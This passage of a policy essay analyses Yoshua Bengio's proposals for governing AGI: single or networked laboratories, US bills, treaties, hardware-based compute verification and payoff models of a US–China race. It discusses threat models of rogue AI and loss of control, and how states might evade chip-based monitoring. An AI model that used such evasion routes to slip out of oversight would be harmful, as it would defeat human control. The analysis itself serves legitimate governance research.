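Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme version, in which Western countries merge all their AGI development into a single project. Companies would no longer race each other, although China might speed up in response. One project might be easier to guard than several, but spies would try harder to get in. The merger would more clearly concentrate power, because no rival company would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else and would work more closely with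 the government. A good charter could require outside checks and wide access, but nobody may be able to enforce it once the project is powerful enough to ignore it.

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, which Forethought's researchers put below 10%. Someone who thought the risk much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing. Bengio writes of frontier "efforts" in the plural, so his proposal need not mean a single project. Forethought also describes a middle option in which several companies continue but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

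American lawmakers have been moving towards something like this middle course. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. The bill was partly meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that a summer of incidents with AI agents had shown that more was needed. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and protection for stronger state laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached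 a full House vote.

By December there were three stronger proposals, described by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much further they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
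- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

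None of the three is law. But Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. So the US government has gained more control over AI than Allison expected, and much sooner. He made an exception for a major catastrophe, and the summer's incidents may have had some of the same political effect.

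These measures fit Bengio's rule better than a government umbrella would, because rival companies would survive and could watch each other. But a licence to release a model would not cover one that a company keeps for its own use, and someone trying to seize power would have good reason to keep the best model private. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have a better chance of noticing such a model. A president could also abuse the power to block models by using it to favour a loyal company.

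### Treaties and shared laboratories

To guard against such abuse, Bengio proposes spreading control among institutions and countries. He wants new checks and balances strong enough to prevent even a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers. International agreements would reduce the chance that one country creates a rogue AI or uses an ASI against another. He suggests that publicly funded bodies build AGI and ASI without day-to-day direction from governments. These bodies would be linked in the network of laboratories he first proposed in 2023.

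Bengio's model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He describes it as subject to the rules of its host countries, which in turn have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He calls both organisations "non-governmental", but they are intergovernmental. Under the CERN Convention of 1953, CERN's members are states, and a council of their delegates runs it, with one vote for each state. The IAEA Statute of 1956 also gives membership to states, whose representatives sit on its Board of Governors.

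The mistake affects the argument because Bengio wants a laboratory at arm's length from governments. CERN's scientists have a lot of freedom in their daily work, but governments control the budget and the main decisions. An AGI laboratory on this model would be only as independent as its member states allowed. The IAEA's authority also differs between CERN's two host countries. Switzerland has to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, while France, which has nuclear weapons, offers only selected civilian facilities for inspection.

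An even more important difference between CERN and an AGI laboratory is that CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Countries can easily accept these terms because discoveries about particles give none of them a military lead. An AGI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous results secret, and members would worry about who could see them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the further problem that, if AI progress becomes very fast, the first project to build AGI may be able to decide what happens next, including whether to return power to others. A treaty could bind a shared laboratory only while the member states were still strong enough to enforce it.

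Bengio's network partly meets this objection, because the other laboratories could resist one that broke the rules. But a small lead could grow quickly once AI did most of the research, so the laboratories would have to share advances almost immediately. Every extra site would also give thieves another place to steal a model. The network therefore reduces the danger of concentrated power but weakens security somewhat, which is the kind of trade-off Bengio warns about in his rule.

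Bengio returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), which names three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that people can flourish alongside the technology only if countries manage it as a global public good. Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits this definition much better than advanced AI itself, whose owners can easily refuse access. Every country benefits from that protection whoever pays for it, so each is tempted to let others pay, which is a good reason for a treaty.

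No government has proposed a laboratory network like Bengio's as its national policy, but some leaders now use similar language about control. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", reported that Andy Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. So far the compact is only a plan for negotiations. It addresses loss of control directly, but its four topics barely cover the risk that a government could use AI it fully controls to seize power. Bengio had asked for more in September, when he told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian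 AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026).

### Checking that countries keep a treaty

Nuclear arms control depends on verification, and Bengio argues that an AGI treaty would too. He says that without a way to check on each other, countries might not sign, and that a treaty they did sign would not prevent a race. History supports the second claim better than the first. More than a hundred countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 even though it has no inspection system, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

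Bengio would check the chips rather than the software, as he had suggested in July 2024. A treaty might, for example, require inspection of any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, and 100,000 chips would need 29 days. A cluster of that size is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

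With hardware-enabled governance, each chip or a sealed device attached to it would count the chip's calculations and record which other chips it worked with. The chip or device would sign this record with a secret key stored in the hardware, so the owner could not forge the record. Inspectors would then use the records to add up the calculations of all the chips involved in one run.

A developer might still lie about what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023) proposes that chips also save occasional digital fingerprints of the model during training. The developer would give inspectors a full account of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short, randomly chosen parts of it. If the results did not match the next fingerprint, they would know the account was false.

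Hardware can also enforce limits directly. A RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which Bengio cites, describes chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence, and chips that can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The second design would prevent anyone from combining small sets of chips into a large training cluster.

None of this would detect chips that lack the device, including the many already in use and any that a country smuggled in or made secretly. A count of calculations is also a poor measure of what the finished model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations, and eventually stay below the limit. They can also make an existing model more capable with a little extra training. A government with the chips on its own territory can spend years trying to break the seals.

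*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends a project whose interim report Bengio cites. It compares two kinds of treaty: one in which the devices only prove that their owner has followed the rules, and one in which they enforce rules that member countries can update with signed instructions. Automatic enforcement would react much faster than diplomats could, but whoever controlled the updates might be able to shut down another country's AI. The paper therefore includes safeguards against abuse of that power. Bengio's rule applies here because a tool to prevent loss of control could concentrate power if one country controlled it.

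In "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. To cheat, a country would have to defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but only after substantial research, because much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined attackers.

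Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. That is still true in December 2026, since no country is known to have put a reliable verification system into use. But he overstated the problem when he added that compliance with any agreement would therefore be "impossible to assess", because satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers could already expose a very large secret data centre. They would be much less likely to reveal a small one, and this limitation matters more each year as training becomes more efficient.

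## The race between states, and how the essay was received

Bengio thinks a race to AGI could greatly worsen the threats to democracy, the rule of law and human control, and he wants verification so that a treaty could prevent one. Pressure to be first makes developers careless, and fear of a rival gives the winner an excuse to use its power. He admits that speeding up will be tempting, but calls the contest "a race where everyone could lose". He names no country in this warning, which also covers companies. He does not say what a country should do if its rival races anyway.

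In the version on his website, Bengio adds that treaties could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian regimes that fear losing the race. He calls them "willing to do anything to lose their power", an obvious slip for "to keep their power". The addition matters because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happens. None of Bengio's four threats covers a war started by a state that lacks advanced AI, since threat (a) concerns adversaries who use it.

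### Bengio on the United States and China

Bengio had been more explicit in July 2024, in his essay on objections to AI safety. He writes that many people in the West worry that China would gain the upper hand if democracies slowed down, perhaps by developing weapons that could win a war with a first strike. China has the same fear about the United States, he writes, and this drives its government to speed up too. Bengio calls the situation "a tragic dilemma". He believes that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and warns that AGI could keep autocrats in power or even lead to an autocratic world government.

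Bengio's solution relies on both countries wanting to avoid loss of control. A rogue ASI would threaten both countries wherever it was built, so neither government wants the other to make a catastrophic mistake, and they could collaborate on safety research that does not also make AI more capable. He adds that nobody has to choose between safety and capability, because there is enough money for both if the work starts now. This is too optimistic, because a laboratory in a race is limited by time as well as money, and even a well-funded one may lose its lead if it waits for a safety result.

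Bengio also worries that governments might race even if loss of control is the greater danger. Centuries of armed conflict have made a rival's supremacy a familiar threat to leaders, while loss of control may seem speculative.

### An illustration with numbers

An invented example, not Bengio's, shows how much depends on that judgement. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 5. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing −10, while a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

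Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% when one state races and 3% when both do. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The same method gives the other results, including those for a more dangerous technology with risks of 10% and 15%.

| Choices | Risks of 2% and 3% | Risks of 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 7.8 for the racer, −11.8 for the other | −1 for the racer, −19 for the other |
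| Both race | −3 each | −15 each |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7.8 rather than 5 if the other holds back, and −3 rather than −11.8 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get −3, although each would get 5 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

At the higher risks, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, because racing alone would give it a payoff of −1. If it expects its rival to race, it does better to race as well, for a payoff of −15 rather than −19. This is a trust dilemma, and verification can resolve it by showing each state that the other is holding back. The evidence does not have to be perfect, because holding back is the better choice as long as a state puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 40%.

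Suppose the higher risks are correct but leaders believe the lower ones. They race expecting a payoff of −3 but actually face −15. Inspections alone might not prevent this, because each government would still think it could gain by cheating. Better evidence about the danger would change their choice, because with these payoffs a government no longer gains by racing alone once the risk it creates is above about 4.5%.

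The example leaves out time. Real states would make many decisions over several years, and a state that caught its rival cheating early could respond, which would make restraint easier to maintain even at the lower risks. The example also leaves out other countries, private companies with their own reasons to race, and the possibility of war. It treats each state as a single person, so it ignores the danger that a leader would use a victory to seize power at home. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the two governments might estimate them very differently.

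### Responses to the essay itself

Bengio's essay received little direct attention. Two other contributors to the Aspen collection discuss the rivalry with China without mentioning his argument. Allison reports that the American national security community is "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI, so many of Bengio's likely readers already held a belief that he never addresses directly.

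But Allison also wants the two countries to explore arms control, which many American strategists dismiss as futile. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be the only nuclear power, but both preferred two nuclear powers to many, so they worked together to stop the weapons spreading. When the United States developed electronic locks to prevent an unauthorised launch, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having similar ones. Bengio's hope for joint safety research follows the same logic, since each country would be safer if the other kept control of its AI.

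Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defence, found less hope at the workshop. He found little optimism there about arms control, although Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in autumn 2023 to hold talks on AI. In his column for Project Syndicate, which also appeared in the Oman Observer as *Artificial intelligence and national security*, he reports that the experts in Aspen thought China was a year or two behind the United States, with advanced chips as its weakest point.

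On 4 November 2024 Anja Manuel, the Aspen Strategy Group's executive director, discussed the collection on *The Truth of the Matter*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The description of the episode, *Navigating National Security in the age of AI* (2024), names Bengio as one of fourteen authors but does not describe his essay. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cited the essay only in a footnote, as an example of the view that ASI is extremely dangerous and that countries must cooperate to avoid the danger.

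Nobody appears to have published a reply devoted to the essay, and no evidence links it to a government decision. Even specialists could overlook it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites four of the works in Bengio's endnotes but not Bengio. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of RAND warned in June 2025 that progress on one AGI risk could make another worse. His warning is very close to Bengio's rule, but he could easily have reached it on his own.

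### The case for getting there first

Before Bengio's essay appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. He argued that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world would depend on who built it first. He thought a comfortable American lead would also make the technology safer, because the United States could use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment. Bengio relies on the same work for his timetable from AGI to ASI but concludes that nobody should race.

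Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coalition strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", which appeared a few days before Bengio's essay. Democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly and slow their adversaries' access to it. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer its benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete. The offer to share benefits makes this more than a plan for domination, but a nuclear-armed government outside the coalition would have to trust that the democracies would never use their superiority against it.

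In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project, devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The following July, the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. American official language was moving away from Bengio's advice. However, Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the more common American goal of keeping a general technological lead over China. A country can pursue that lead without rushing to build ASI, by making better chips and using AI more widely.

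### The case against racing

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in a post called "The Hopium Wars". He argued that developers were not on course to learn how to control AGI before they built it, so the coalition would be racing towards a machine it could not control. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards on its own companies, because neither government would want its companies to lose control of AI. They could then press other countries to follow. This plan would require less trust than Bengio's treaty, but it would work only if both governments already took loss of control seriously.

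Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it, and that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the leader. A nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres while it still could, hoping to keep the war limited. If the leader's security were poor, the rival could steal the technology and keep up, while good security would give the rival more reason to attack.

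This develops the danger that Bengio mentioned only briefly, in the sentence he added about nuclear-armed regimes. Katzke and Futerman also strengthen his other two warnings. They argue that one state could gain such a large advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. They also argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same power over their fellow citizens.

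Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their sample payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will, and fairly weak verification would be enough. This result depends on the numbers they chose, however. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim that any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both states prefer restraint. But in the invented example, a state still does better by racing when the risk is 2%, which is not negligible.

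They also describe a situation in which racing would be rational. In it, the United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese supremacy as bad as loss of control, so it would go ahead. A treaty could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds ASI, so the case against racing depends heavily on whether a treaty would work.

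*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, proposes a way to prevent a race without relying on a treaty. Under this system, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build superintelligence. States would use spies or cyberattacks first and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If they all believed these threats, none would gain by rushing ahead.

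Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such threats might work for a while, but not for ever. Attackers would have no obvious target once developers no longer needed huge data centres. If companies also learned to stop cyberattacks, attackers would have only missiles left, and a false report about one data centre could start a war. Deterrence is therefore a poor substitute for Bengio's treaty, although it might still be better than an open race.

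Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether anyone could win the race. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, dominating a rival might require a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, while people who favour racing tend to assume that at some point a one-level lead would be enough. A rival could prevent a large lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging its developer. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might not produce a winner, since it would also make loss of control more likely.

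Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in a series of payoff tables. At first, a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0, while each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. The dangers of racing then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about winning lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense, because racing is now as good as restraint if the rival holds back and still better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. Their conclusion thus depends on their further argument that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while restraint leaves room for cooperation that benefits both.

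### Speed, secrecy and nuclear weapons

The papers collected by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, include a different argument for developing AGI quickly. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Once it arrives, AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less reason to hurry.

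Kreps's argument also requires that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published tests and the size of training runs, but a race would give them strong reasons to hide this information. She rejects the idea that AGI would be a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She is defending fast, open development, so she disagrees with Bengio about speed but much less about rivalry.

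In the same collection, Miles Brundage gives some of the best evidence for Bengio's claim that competition makes developers less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes withheld finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that more mature safety procedures explain part of the change. Governments might behave differently from companies, but the same companies would probably do much of the work in a race between states.

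James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, challenges the idea that AGI would let one state dominate all others. He argues that it would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, states have less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it. In the invented example, reducing the value of winning from 10 to 6 would make restraint the best response to a restrained rival even at the 2% risk. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might still attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain such a capability.

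### Prospects for an agreement between the United States and China

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian systems often look the same, so inspectors would have to see too many secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe but are more hopeful about ASI, because a project to build it would need exceptionally large data centres and would stand out from ordinary business. Both views could be right, since one concerns AI in general and the other ASI, but the more hopeful view holds only while ASI would need data centres of that size.

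In November 2024, a month after Bengio's essay appeared, Biden and Xi agreed that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. The agreement showed that the two governments could share an interest in human control, as Bengio and Allison had hoped. It was much easier to reach than a limit on AGI, because neither government had to give up a technology it expected to make it richer or stronger.

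In a January 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, panellists warned against describing competition between the United States and China as a simple or symmetric race to AGI. American companies often emphasise breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way, and that an American decision to start one could persuade China to join.
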